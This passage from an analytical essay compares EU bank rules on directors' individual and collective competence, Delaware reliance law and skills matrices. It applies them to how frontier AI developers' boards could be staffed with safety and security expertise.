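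But part of the federation's argument was against a stricter rule than the draft contains. It read the draft as apparently requiring each member to have "deep expertise" in every area, whereas the draft asks for an understanding that fits the member's responsibilities. A director can understand that flooding might make borrowers default without being able to build a climate model. The federation's objection to the growing number of subjects is stronger, since even a modest requirement becomes demanding when it covers enough subjects.

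One of its proposals would also weaken oversight. It suggested either removing a paragraph on individual knowledge or applying it only to executive directors, with non-executives needing specific knowledge only where this was compatible with a diversity of profiles. Non-executives are there to check the executives, but this would excuse them from knowledge the executives must have. If an AI developer adopted the same rule, its chief executive could understand the safety tests while its non-executives did not.

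Support for the federation's position is difficult to judge from the consultation. EBA (2026) lists 17 responses, mostly from associations of banks and other financial firms, which would bear the cost of a stricter test. None came from a consumer group. The two authorities themselves oppose the position most clearly, on the grounds that the members are jointly accountable.

### Fields covered only on paper

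A board that collectively has the right expertise may still lack some of it when it makes a decision, because specialists miss meetings and leave. The table shows how quickly these absences and departures add up for a board that must cover four fields. It assumes that each specialist attends nine meetings in ten, that one in six leaves each year, and that absences and departures are unrelated.

| | One specialist per field | Two specialists per field |
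|---|---|---|
| Chance that all four fields have a specialist present at a given meeting | 66% | 96% |
| Chance that at least one field loses all its original specialists within a year | 52% | 11% |

A board with one specialist per field would pass a simple collective test but would be missing a specialist at about a third of its meetings. EIOPA asks insurers to involve at least two of the people who run the company in any significant decision, but the specialist in the subject doesn't have to be one of them.

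Defenders of the collective test can fairly reply that these faults come from bad design. A company could require two specialists for each field, forbid a vote on releasing a model when no director with security expertise is present, and plan successions a year ahead. These measures are more demanding, since two specialists in each of four fields would fill an eight-person board unless some directors covered two fields. Still, it is probably easier to find eight people who each excel in one field than eight who are good at all four.

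A harder problem is that specialists can be outvoted. Two security specialists can explain a danger clearly and still lose by six votes to two. Defenders of judging the board as a whole would say that this is how boards should work, since specialists can be wrong and a release decision also involves money and law. They could also let the specialists delay a decision until an outsider has reviewed their objection. But a delay only helps if the other six members can judge the review, which is a reason for them to have some security knowledge of their own.

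### Who answers for a gap

A board may fail a collective test without any particular director being at fault, so powers over individuals are an awkward way to enforce it. The European Union states in a recital to the 2025 amendment that supervisors should be able to remove a person who is no longer fit, but removing one of eight suitable directors only creates a vacancy for someone with the knowledge the board lacks.

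The usual defence of judging the board as a whole is that every member is accountable for a gap in its expertise, although a shared duty is easy to neglect. EIOPA regards the board as ultimately responsible for the company, and says that members must be able to carry out certain tasks themselves as well as take the blame when things go wrong. The Centro ruling on directors' duties is also compatible with a collective test at appointment, because a company can choose a director for their knowledge of one field and a court can still expect them to read the accounts.

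A better answer is to write down who is responsible for each field. The draft EU guidelines tell banks to use a map of members' duties when they assess collective suitability, and to check that the map covers every relevant duty. The European Banking Federation asked for references to the map, and to the individual statements of responsibilities that go with it, to be removed. It argued that the banking directive doesn't provide for using the statements in this way and that other company documents already describe directors' roles. Those may be sound legal points, but the federation is defending a collective test while opposing a tool that would make it easier to see who should have acted.

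Even a complete map would not settle who must notice a missing specialist and recruit one. The nomination committee could have that duty, with a deadline and a requirement to explain publicly if it misses the deadline. Where an outside body chooses a company's directors, the duty would have to apply to that body too. The OpenAI Foundation could take on the whole duty. Anthropic's trust appoints only four of the seven directors, so it would have to agree with whoever chooses the other three on who would find the security expert.

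## Rules that combine a minimum for every director with specialists on the board

A combined rule sets a minimum level of competence for every director and also requires specialists on the board. Its supporters think that specialists catch problems other directors would miss, while the minimum enables the other directors to judge the concerns specialists raise. Suppose an AI developer's testers report that a new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. A director who has run such tests notices that the testers gave the model only a few minutes for each task. The other directors would probably have missed this, but if they know roughly how the tests work, they can see why a few minutes might be too short and tell whether the chief executive has answered the objection or changed the subject.

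EU bank law already contains both requirements, and its history shows some of the ways a combined rule can fall short.

### Two tests in one article

The Capital Requirements Directive sets many of the EU's rules for banks, and its Article 91 covers their directors. The article's current version comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024), known as CRD VI. Member states had until 10 January 2026 to put CRD VI into national law, and most of it applied from the next day, according to CMS's *The management of ESG risks by credit institutions pursuant to CRD VI*.

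Under the individual test in Article 91(1), members of the management body must at all times have sufficient knowledge, skills and experience to perform their duties. Article 91(2a) adds that each member must act with enough independence of mind to challenge decisions and oversee management. The collective test in Article 91(2b) requires the body as a whole to know enough to understand the bank's activities, its risks and the effects it has in the short, medium and long term.

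None of these paragraphs specifies how much knowledge is enough. The directive requires EBA to issue guidelines on what adequate collective knowledge means, but not on individual knowledge. EBA and ESMA have set an individual minimum anyway, which gives banks some room to argue that the authorities have gone further than the legislators asked.

### How a bank and its supervisor assess a candidate

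Under the draft guidelines that ESMA and EBA published in February 2026, a bank first describes the vacant position, including its duties, the abilities it requires and the time it will take. The bank then collects evidence about the candidate from sources such as certificates, references, interviews and questionnaires, and checks it as far as possible.

The bank also assesses the board as it would be with the candidate on it, including what the candidate would add, usually with a skills matrix. The non-executives are responsible for the final result. If shareholders elect the directors, the bank should tell them its findings before they vote.

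The individual and collective assessments can lead to different conclusions, so under the draft, banks should consider the result of each when making the other. An excellent banker may easily pass the individual assessment and still be the wrong choice for a board that has four bankers and nobody who understands software.

The supervisor then reviews the bank's assessment. The bank must show that a candidate is suitable, and if its evidence is insufficient, the supervisor should object unless the bank can fix the problem. The supervisor may interview the candidate and should normally decide within four months. It may also observe board meetings to see how well the board functions, which is valuable because a CV doesn't show whether a specialist speaks up or whether the other directors listen.

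Supervisors in some member states make this assessment before a director starts work, and those in others make it afterwards, as Huertas, Wilkowski and Baumann explain in *EBA and ESMA consultation on revised joint Guidelines on the suitability assessment*. In countries where the assessment comes afterwards, CRD VI now obliges large banks to apply at least 30 working days before a new executive director or chair starts. If the supervisor has concerns, it must raise them with the bank in what the directive calls an "enhanced dialogue".

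The requirement to apply in advance doesn't cover ordinary non-executives. In those countries, a bank can notify the supervisor of a new non-executive up to two weeks after the appointment, and the assessment can take another four months. Someone who fails it could therefore have voted on the board for more than four months, which at an AI developer would be long enough to vote on the release of a new model. Letting non-executives start before they are assessed seems backwards in a system that relies on them to check the executives.

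### What happens when there is a gap

The directive and the draft give both the bank and its supervisor remedies for each kind of gap.

| | One member falls short | The board as a whole falls short |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank should do | Refuse or replace the person, unless the gap in knowledge, skills or experience is easy to close | Correct the gap in good time, for instance by recruiting, training or moving duties between members |
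| What the supervisor can do | Block or remove the person, or require the bank to train them | Require training for the board, a new division of tasks or a change in its composition |

The draft is more lenient about a lack of knowledge than a lack of integrity. This is reasonable because people can acquire knowledge much more reliably than integrity. Under the draft, a new director should receive key information within a month and finish induction within six months. A director appointed with a known gap in knowledge should close it before starting if possible, and within a year at the latest.

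A year is too long for a director of a frontier AI developer to go without understanding the company's safety tests, though it may be reasonable for a banker who needs to learn about data protection. If the METR trend described earlier continues, the length of task that models can complete would grow about tenfold in a year. The company could let such a director attend meetings but not vote on releases until they reach the minimum.

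At the leading AI developers, as at some banks, an outside body may choose some of the directors. Article 91(14) requires a bank to have safeguards to make sure a director is suitable even when its board has no say in the appointment. Under the draft, the bank should assess the new director as soon as the outside body appoints them, offer training for any gaps, and make sure they are suitable within six to twelve months. OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same for directors whom the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust appoints, though it would be better if those bodies assessed them first.

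### What the 2026 draft would change

The 2021 guidelines, which Better Regulation's *Adequate knowledge, skills and experience* (2021) reproduces, already required every member to have an appropriate understanding of areas outside their own responsibility. The draft's most important change to the individual test is to add "including all of the areas specified in paragraph 77". Paragraph 77 lists the fourteen areas that the board must cover collectively, so each member would also need an appropriate understanding of all fourteen.

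The European Banking Federation objected to this, as described above. ESMA and EBA expect the revised guidelines as a whole to cost banks little, but they don't discuss the added words in their impact assessment. The cost will depend on how supervisors interpret an "appropriate" understanding. The change mostly spells out what joint accountability already implied if directors only have to be able to follow a discussion of each subject, but the federation's fears will look more reasonable if supervisors start to examine every director on fourteen subjects.

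The draft also puts more emphasis on technology. The board would collectively have to know the requirements of the EU's AI Act and of DORA. CRD VI now names technology risk as a subject for induction and training, and the draft adds training on how the bank uses AI. For large banks, supervisors would have to assess the chief financial officer and the heads of risk management, compliance and internal audit, even those who aren't on the board. This matters because non-executives get much of their information from these people.

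Law firm Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA and the EBA consult on draft suitability Guidelines under CRD6* (2026) predicts that the new text won't overhaul firms' governance but will require them to do more to demonstrate competence in technology. That seems right, since both tests already existed.

The change is also coming slowly. CRD VI required EBA to issue its guidelines by 10 July 2026, but at a public hearing in April 2026, two EBA officials gave the end of February 2027 as the target for the final version (Bouzemarene and Steinbach-Shmeljov, 2026, *Consultation Papers on the suitability package*). The 2021 guidelines remain in effect until the new ones enter into force (EBA, 2026). If rules about AI knowledge take this long to revise, they should probably not name particular techniques or tests.

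### The ECB's policy on technology expertise

Before these revisions, a bank's board had to understand technology if the bank's business depended on it. The earlier wording in Better Regulation's *Collective suitability criteria* requires the board to cover all the areas of knowledge its activities call for, "with sufficient expertise among members". Despite this general duty, supervisors kept finding boards that knew too little about computer systems and cyberattacks. In March 2024 Anneli Tuominen, a member of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, said in Bufacchi's *Interview with Il Sole 24 Ore* (2024) that some boards still had no member with specific IT expertise.

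The ECB, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, responded with a more specific policy. The ECB's *New policy for more bank board expertise on ICT and security risks* (2024) took effect on 1 March 2024 and has three main parts:

- Every member of the management body must have a sufficient understanding of technology and security risks. So must the heads of risk management, compliance and internal audit.
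- At least one non-executive should have relevant and recent expertise in these risks. The ECB considers five years of practical experience an adequate threshold.
- The yearly training mentioned earlier is only "good practice", so it carries less weight than the first two.

The other directors remain responsible for a subject even when the board has a specialist in it. Skadden makes a similar point about DORA and NIS2, under which boards can't delegate technology risk to the company's chief information security officer.

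The ECB's policy is the closest existing model for a rule about AI expertise. Bank boards had to oversee cybersecurity, a fast-changing technical subject that most of their members had never worked in and that managers knew far more about. A frontier AI developer's board has the same difficulty with the company's main product. The ECB also placed the specialist among the non-executives, who were most likely to lack this knowledge. An AI developer that copied the policy would require all directors to understand how the company tests and protects its models, and would appoint at least one non-executive who had recently done that kind of work.

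The five-year threshold would need adjusting for AI. The ECB says the threshold comes from experience, but publishes no data to support it. Five years of practice is common in corporate security, but five years ago ChatGPT didn't exist and few people were testing language models for dangerous capabilities. A strict threshold would exclude many of the best candidates, and might favour someone who spent a decade on older kinds of machine learning and has never tested a modern model. How recent the experience is should count for more than the number of years, so two or three years of directly relevant work, ending not long before the appointment, would be a better guide.

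The draft bank guidelines also list, among useful skills for directors, withholding consent from new products when they are "unable to gauge the risks properly" because they don't understand the design or its basic assumptions. An AI developer could sensibly adopt this as a default for individual directors. A director who can't follow the case for a release should vote to wait rather than assume that the specialist understood it. A board that took the rule literally, however, might never approve a large AI model, because nobody fully understands how these models work.

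### Belgium's extra specialist

The National Bank of Belgium's *Collective suitability* goes further than the ECB by recommending that at least one executive and one non-executive have knowledge, skills and specific experience in information technology and security. It does not specify a minimum number of years of experience.

The executive would know the bank's own systems, including the old ones, and the non-executive could question what the executive reports. They could also talk in detail before a meeting, which may reveal problems that a summary for the full board would leave out. But an executive who runs the systems can't independently check them, so the Belgian recommendation provides only one specialist who can challenge management.

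The part of the recommendation about executive directors would add little AI expertise to an AI developer's board, because the chief executive or another executive director will usually know the field well. It could help more with security, because a head of security who sat on the board could warn the other directors without going through the chief executive. The chief executive would probably still decide that person's pay and future at the company, however.

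### Whether one specialist is enough

The table uses the invented figures from earlier sections. A specialist has a 60% chance of noticing a mistake. A moderately informed director has a 2% chance if the mistake is obscure and a 20% chance if it is ordinary. A director who knows nothing about the field never notices one. All eight directors read the paper separately.

| Board of eight | Chance that someone notices an obscure mistake | Chance that someone notices an ordinary mistake |
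|---|---|---|
| Eight moderately informed directors | 15% | 83% |
| Two specialists, six who know nothing about the field | 84% | 84% |
| One specialist, seven moderately informed | 65% | 92% |
| Two specialists, six moderately informed | 86% | 96% |

Adding one specialist to a moderately informed board helps it catch many more obscure mistakes, but it still misses about a third of them, roughly twice as many as the board with two specialists and six directors who know nothing. If noticing mistakes were all that mattered, a company worried mainly about obscure ones would therefore do better to add a second specialist than to require a minimum level of knowledge from everyone else.

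Specialists also have to win votes, which should be easier on the last board in the table than on the second. The table also leaves out absences and departures, which hurt a board with one specialist most. If that person attends nine meetings in ten, the board's chance of catching an obscure mistake at a given meeting falls from 65% to about 60%. If they resign, it falls to around 13% until the company finds a replacement.

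If a lone specialist disagrees with management, no one else on the board can confirm that the worry is reasonable, and after a few false alarms the other directors may stop listening. Requiring a minimum of expertise from every director reduces this problem but can't remove it, because a moderately informed director can ask a cryptographer good questions without being able to tell whether the answers are right. For AI safety and security, where errors may be hard to spot and very harmful, two non-executive specialists in each field seem much safer than one.

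### The costs of both approaches

A combined rule leaves fewer candidates than a specialist requirement alone, because the specialists must also reach the minimum in the other fields. Suppose 100 people have the security expertise that an AI developer needs, and reaching the minimum in one of the other three fields makes them no more or less likely to reach it in another. If 90% of them could reach the minimum in each field, about 73 would qualify. If only 50% could, 12 or 13 would. A company that insists on specialists therefore has an extra reason to keep the general minimum modest.

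Recent expertise can also conflict with independence. The draft bank guidelines presume that a former senior employee who reported directly to the board is not independent for at least three years after leaving, although the bank may argue otherwise. An AI developer's former head of security might know more about its weaknesses than anyone else, but much of that knowledge would be out of date after three years away. Someone recruited from a competitor would avoid this problem but might own shares in the competitor or have a duty to keep its secrets. Universities, government institutes and independent testing organisations may be better places to look, but they employ few people with this experience.

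Companies would also compete with their supervisors for the same people. Tuominen said that the ECB needed to recruit more technology experts and that the shortage of skilled labour might make this difficult.

For banks, at least, there should be evidence on whether the benefits justify the drawbacks. The ECB said when it announced its policy that it would assess the effect on boards' collective knowledge and might then revise the policy. The most useful evidence would show whether boards that appointed an expert went on to reject or change more of management's technology plans, and whether the changes were good ones. Counting the boards that appointed an expert would only measure compliance. CRD VI also requires the EBA to report by the end of 2029 on how well the assessment procedures work, but not on the collective test itself.

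### Proportionality and case-by-case judgement

EU bank law adjusts its requirements to each bank to keep these costs down. The ECB considers a bank's size, its exposure to technology risks and the position a director will hold. It also judges each case separately, with "no automaticity", so a bank without a technology specialist may still pass. A small lender with simple systems might satisfy the ECB with well-trained directors and a good outside adviser, while a large digital bank might need several specialists. The minimum in the draft guidelines similarly depends on a member's responsibilities.

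This reasonably answers the objection that one rule can't fit every bank. It also helps with the opposite objection, that one specialist is too few, because a supervisor can ask a riskier bank for more. ESMA and EBA warn that a firm's size may not show how much risk it faces. That warning applies strongly to AI developers, since a company with a few thousand employees can release a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

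Discretion only works if someone competent and independent exercises it. A bank has to persuade a supervisor who can interview its directors, observe its meetings and remove people. Frontier AI developers have no equivalent supervisor for their boards. A developer that adopted the ECB's policy voluntarily would decide for itself whether its circumstances justified an exception. It might be busiest, and least inclined to look for another safety specialist, in the years when it most needed one.

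An AI developer that has no supervisor would do better to write a minimum number of specialists into its bylaws or charter and use case-by-case judgement only to require more. If a specialist left, the company could have a few months to find a replacement, but it would have to bring in an outside expert before the board voted on any release during that time.

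## The case for relying on management and outside experts

An outside expert can fill in for a few months when a specialist director resigns, but some people think boards should rely on management and outsiders all the time. In their view, directors mainly need the judgement to weigh one risk against another, notice an evasive answer and decide whether to trust the chief executive. A board can get technical knowledge from the company's employees or from hired experts, much as a patient consults a surgeon without studying medicine.

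A board can hire outside experts as it needs them, consulting a cryptographer in March and a biologist in June, and can find others when the field changes. Far more people could probably serve as advisers than as specialist directors, because some who would refuse a directorship over the time or legal risk may agree to advise for two weeks, and advisers are not expected to understand the company's finances.

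### Whether a board needs an AI expert

In April 2026, Gesser, Juergens and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton set out much of this case in *Board Oversight of AI*, a memorandum for companies in general. They argue that few people have both deep AI expertise and the qualities a public company director needs. They also think that very few companies depend on AI so fundamentally that they need an AI expert on the board. If a company does appoint one, people may ask why it has no expert in cybersecurity, political risk or the environment.

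They also object that the other directors may defer too much to the expert, so that the board debates less and becomes worse at judging management's approach for itself. Over time, the other directors may also have less incentive to learn about AI because a colleague already understands it. Another objection is that many AI experts have worked in the technology industry, so they may own shares in AI companies or have commercial ties to suppliers.

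The lawyers say a board can instead rely on managers such as a chief technology officer, who would report regularly on how the company uses AI and what could go wrong. Outside counsel, consultants and technical advisers can teach the directors and review the company's procedures. But the lawyers don't oppose expert directors. They say the difficulties "should not dissuade" a company that finds a suitable candidate, and that every director needs baseline AI literacy.

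AI is fundamental to few companies, but a frontier AI developer is one of them, so the memorandum gives it little reason to do without experts on its board. The warnings about a small pool of candidates and conflicts of interest do apply to it, probably more strongly than to other companies. The warning that directors will defer to an expert colleague is harder to assess, because the memorandum offers no evidence of how often this happens, though experiments on group decisions have tested something similar. Directors who would defer to a specialist colleague would probably also defer to the chief technology officer, whom they are supposed to oversee, so if they have to defer to somebody, a non-executive seems safer.

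### Whom Delaware directors may rely on

The legal basis for this approach is subsection (e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, usually called section 141(e). It makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on any of the following:

- the company's records
- information, opinions and reports from its officers, employees or board committees
- information, opinions and reports from anyone else, on matters that the director reasonably believes are within that person's expertise, provided that the company or someone acting for it selected the person with reasonable care

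The same protection covers directors of Delaware nonprofits by default. The subsection names board committees but not individual fellow directors, so a director who relies on a specialist colleague is probably better protected if the colleague reports through a committee.

Good faith is the hardest of these conditions to define. Alexandros Rokas explains in *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) that Delaware directors, unlike directors in Australia, where the Centro case was decided, don't have to make their own inquiry into an expert's report. But a Delaware court has held that they are entitled to "good faith, not blind reliance". They lose the protection if they consciously disregard their duties, ignore warning signs or accept only favourable advice. They also lose it if they know the advice is wrong, whether from their own expertise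 or from an employee's tip, but not if they merely should have known.

As a result, a machine-learning researcher on an AI developer's board who recognises that a safety report is mistaken can't rely on it, while a colleague who doesn't understand the report can. Experts therefore carry more legal risk than other directors, as they do under the UK's duty of care.

Uebler, in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2010), sets out how shareholders can overcome the defence when they accuse directors of carelessness. If an expert advised the board, the shareholders must allege specific facts that would show at least one of these things:

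- The directors did not actually rely on the expert.
- They did not rely on the expert in good faith.
- They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence.
- Nobody chose the expert with reasonable care, and the directors were to blame for that.
- The board failed to consider something so obvious that the failure was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said.
- The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

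The fifth ground matters most here because it covers questions the board never asked. Even an excellent report on a model's capabilities might not protect directors who never considered whether someone could steal the model.

Courts have also refused the defence to directors with a personal interest in the decision. The directors of ICN Pharmaceuticals awarded themselves cash bonuses after taking a pay consultant's advice, and the court made one of them repay his $3 million with interest. Uebler thinks the courts are wrong, since the statute contains no such exception. Owning ordinary shares in the company doesn't normally count as a personal interest, because the other shareholders benefit in the same way. But a director with a large investment in a data-centre business might well have a personal interest in the AI developer's decision to sign a contract with that business.

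Section 141(e) deals with whether directors are personally liable, not whether they oversaw the company well. Directors can choose an expert carefully, rely on the advice in good faith and still approve a dangerous model.

### When management doesn't tell the board

Relying on management works only if managers pass on what they know, and Delaware law requires directors to make some effort to ensure that they do. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* concerned Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) summarises the shareholders' allegations that the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for hearing about food safety reports, and that managers knew of problems and didn't tell the directors. The court held that a board acts in bad faith if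 it utterly fails to try to set up a reasonable reporting system.

The Boeing case shows the value and the limits of reporting to the board. Until April 2019, Boeing's board had no committee for airplane safety and relied on whatever managers decided to tell it, according to LexPlug's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Employees' complaints about pressure to build the 737 MAX quickly did not reach the directors. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and shareholders sued. Under a settlement that the court approved in 2022, Boeing created a safety committee and required regular reports to the board. In addition to improving the reporting, it promised to have at least three directors with knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety.

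In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Shareholders sued again, but this time Zurn (2026) dismissed the claim, in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, because directors are liable only for bad faith and these directors had taken safety seriously. They had discussed it at every board meeting, the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and employees could raise concerns confidentially.

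The new system protected the directors from liability without preventing the accident, although one accident is little evidence of how many others it may have prevented. In 2023, management told the board that the rate at which workers wrongly certified manufacturing steps had been steady since 2021, and that its efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn saw this as a problem that management was working on and that needed no action from the board. But a board can receive a candid report like that every year and still not know whether management's efforts are good enough.

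The ruling also distinguishes breaches of the law from business risk, where directors have much more freedom. Where no law sets a safety standard for AI models, a Delaware court might treat much of the danger they pose as business risk. An AI developer that did only what the courts required could then have quite weak oversight.

### Advisers, auditors and ethics boards

A board that wants to check management's account can hire an independent adviser, such as a security firm or an organisation that tests models. Section 141(e) lets anyone acting for the company choose the adviser, so executives can end up choosing who examines their own work. They usually also control the adviser's access to models, test results and staff. An adviser who hopes for more work from them has a reason to be lenient. It would be better for the non-executive directors to choose the adviser, write the question and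 receive the report directly. They could also require management to tell them whenever it refuses the adviser access.

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, and are organisationally independent of senior management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes their role in a common three-layer arrangement. The teams that make the products are responsible for managing the risks, a risk or compliance team helps and challenges those teams, and the auditors review the whole system. The board learns how serious a risk is from the head of risk, and the head of audit advises it on how reliable that assessment is.

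At an AI developer, auditors could look for dangerous capabilities that nobody had tested for. They could watch for bias in how staff interpret test results, since the people who evaluate a model have often helped build it and want it released. They could attend meetings and read internal documents to find out whether the company was following the intent of its own safety rules or only meeting their formal requirements. Employees could also bring them concerns that would be too sensitive to raise outside the company.

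Internal auditors can see much more than a visiting adviser, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, which is a good reason for the audit committee to appoint the head of audit and set that person's pay. Audits might also delay a release by weeks or months, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. In 2024, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, based on public information. Studies have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

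A company can also set up an ethics board to advise its directors on matters such as research priorities and model releases. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, compare boards of employees with boards of outsiders. Employees can get information more easily, but the company can disband their board, and they may suffer for giving unwelcome advice. Outsiders who work under a contract are more independent but take longer to learn what is going on. The company's directors often choose the first members, but the ethics board is more independent if it picks their successors.

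Some of these boards have failed. Google announced one and shut it down a week later, after protests over its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the 11 members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Most can only advise, unlike Anthropic's trust, which appoints directors.

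### What directors need to know to use an expert

Schuett and colleagues note that directors need some expertise in risk to act on expert advice. They also need some knowledge to choose an adviser, because someone who knows nothing about security will struggle to tell a leading researcher from an articulate consultant. Directors can check references, ask several independent people for names and find out whether a candidate has ever given a client bad news. But at an AI developer, the best-informed people they could ask are often the executives they oversee.

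Framing the question can be just as difficult. Suppose a board hires a firm to test whether a chatbot's safeguards work, and the firm reports that they do. The company also plans to let business customers fine-tune the underlying model, training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A director who knew this would have asked for a second test, and so would a good adviser, but only if the adviser knew about the plan.

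Adding more advisers doesn't solve this problem if they all depend on management for information. In the earlier invented example, a specialist had a 60% chance of noticing an obscure mistake. If management's summary leaves out the evidence half the time, an adviser who sees only the summary has a 30% chance of noticing the mistake, and two such advisers have a 42% chance between them. Adding more advisers could never raise the chance above 50%. One auditor with the same skill and full access to the records would have a 60% chance.

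Supporters of relying on outside expertise can reply that the main danger is dependence on management, and that independent reporting lines reduce it. If an auditor can read the original test results, directors don't need to know which ones to request. The board can also ask every adviser what questions it has missed, which takes no technical knowledge.

Relying on management and outside experts works well when directors lack information, but it doesn't help much when the experts disagree. If the head of audit tells the board that the testers gave a model too little time, the chief scientist may reply that more time would have made no difference. The directors then have to decide who is right. They could hire a third expert, but finding one would take time, and management may be pressing for a release that week. None of these experts has a vote, and an adviser can raise the matter at the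 next meeting only if invited.

An AI developer would get more from auditors and advisers if it also had specialist directors. A non-executive director who had tested models could chair the committee that the auditors report to, help choose the advisers, and check that their questions covered the model versions the company planned to release.

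## How skills matrices and board evaluations measure a board

A company must find out what its directors know before it can apply a competence rule or decide which outside experts it needs. Companies usually record this in a skills matrix, a table with a row for each director, a column for each field and a rating in each cell. A matrix can't show whether directors use what they know, so many companies also conduct a board evaluation, a periodic review of how well the board and its members work.

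### Building a matrix

A company that starts from its directors' strengths and picks fields to match them will always end up with a flattering matrix. It does better to start from the decisions the board has to make, and to work in this order:

1. Choose the fields. Each should be narrow enough that two people with the top rating could do roughly the same job on the board. "Technology" is too broad, because it covers both someone who ran a phone network and someone who trains language models.
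2. Define each rating by what a director has done or can do. Two assessors will disagree about "good knowledge" much more often than about "ran security for a large company within the past five years".
3. Rate each director, and write the evidence next to the rating so that somebody else can check it.
4. Compare the ratings with what the company needs. The board should set the required ratings before it sees the actual ones, or it will be tempted to need whatever it already has.
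5. Act on the gaps by training or recruiting, with a deadline and a named person responsible.

For an AI developer, the four fields used so far may be too broad. A researcher who makes models more capable and one who tests them for dangerous abilities would both get the top rating for AI technology and safety, though only the second has done the work the board most needs to check. Splitting the field would show the difference but make the table larger.

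### The template for EU banks

ESMA and EBA's draft guidelines come with a spreadsheet matrix for banks. Banks can adapt it or use another method that meets the guidelines' criteria. Either way, they have to compare the knowledge the board has with the knowledge it needs. When they assess an individual director, they should also check that the board's committees have the right mix of people.

According to the European Banking Federation, the updated template explicitly covers AI, computer systems, and environmental and social risks. The federation approved of this and of banks' freedom to adapt the template, but called the descriptions of directors' skills "excessively detailed" and asked for a simpler version. ESMA and EBA's *Final Report on Guidelines on the Assessment of the Suitability* (2018) records that some respondents found an earlier version of the matrix burdensome, especially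 for small firms, and feared that it would reduce the assessment to box-ticking. The two authorities answered that the matrix was optional.

The National Bank of Belgium lists fourteen areas that a bank's board should generally cover. A skills matrix based on that list would have 112 ratings to agree on for a board of eight, and a busy nomination committee could fill in most of them without much thought. Information technology and security share one of the fourteen areas, so an AI developer that copied the list would have a single column for most of what could go badly wrong, and others for subjects that matter much less to it, such as money laundering.

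Another part of the draft would suit an AI developer better. Under it, banks should also assess whether the board's decisions show that it understands money laundering and environmental and social risks. An AI developer could do the same for safety by checking, for its last three release decisions, what the directors asked, which risks they discussed and whether they changed anything. This would be much better evidence of understanding than a rating based on a CV.

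### What companies publish

US companies usually describe their directors' skills in the proxy statement, which they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Proxy Analyst's *Director Explorer*, a database of directors, shows the kind of label they use. It lists seven skills for Aart de Geus, a director of the chip equipment maker Applied Materials. Three refer to technology or innovation, but none specifies what he can do. A reader can work it out because the database also lists him as executive chair of Synopsys, which makes chip design software. For a less well-known director, the label "Growth and Emerging Technologies" could mean having built AI systems or having invested in companies that did. Another of the labels, "Government Policy and Sustainability", is even harder to interpret, since plenty of people know about one and not the other.

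*Director Skills* (2025), by the disclosure consultancy Labrador, includes an example of a company whose "Cybersecurity Expertise" category covers experience in cybersecurity, intelligence and data protection. A retired intelligence chief and a privacy specialist might both qualify without ever having defended a network. The company also states that all its directors have senior leadership experience, which may be true and desirable but doesn't help an investor decide which of them to vote for.

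### One board under four rules

A hypothetical AI developer has seven directors, two of them executives. Its skills matrix rates each director's skills from 0 to 3. A 1 means the director can follow a discussion, a 2 means the director has solid practical knowledge, and a 3 means the director is a specialist.

| Director | Technology and safety | Security | Policy | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
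| Chief executive | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| President (executive) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Investor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety researcher | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Former general | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Chief executive from another industry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Former finance official | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Whether this is a competent board depends on the rule.

| Rule | Result | What the board would have to do |
|---|---|---|
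| Every director has at least 1 in every field | Only the two executives pass | Raise six ratings of 0, spread over five directors |
| At least one non-executive has a 3 in each field | The board passes | Nothing |
| At least two non-executives have a 3 in each field | The board fails on technology and on security | Add a specialist in each of the two fields |
| Every director has at least 1 in technology, and at least one non-executive has a 3 in each field | The board fails | Train three directors in technology |

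If a regulator removed everyone who failed the first rule, only the executives would be left, with nobody to oversee them. But training could close all six gaps if the company set the standard for a score of 1 as modestly as the earlier discussion of competence bars suggested. The third rule would be harder to satisfy, even though no individual director fails it. No course will turn a retired finance official into a security specialist, so the company would have to find one or two new people.

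The board passes the second rule as it stands. But if the safety researcher and the chief executive disagreed about a capability test, three of the other four non-executives couldn't follow the argument. The fourth rule addresses this weakness. Training three people is realistic, although it would probably take more time than companies usually give it. Non-executives at the largest banks averaged only 2.6 days of training, according to data that EBA collected in 2015 and included in its final report with ESMA.

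A company can also use the matrix to prepare for resignations by deleting each row in turn and applying the rule again. If the former general leaves, the highest security rating among the non-executives drops from 3 to 1, and the board no longer passes the second rule. Policy is still covered because the former finance official is also rated 3 on it. If the safety researcher leaves, the board fails on technology. The board could lose any one of the other three non-executives and still pass, so the company should look for successors to the general and the researcher first.

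A board's average rating for a skill can be misleading. On this board, the chief executive and the safety researcher account for six of the eight points for technology. Only two of the five non-executives, the researcher and the investor, have a rating of at least 1, which means they can follow the subject. The board's average is still 1.14. If the investor left, it would rise to 1.17, even though only one of the four remaining non-executives could follow the subject.

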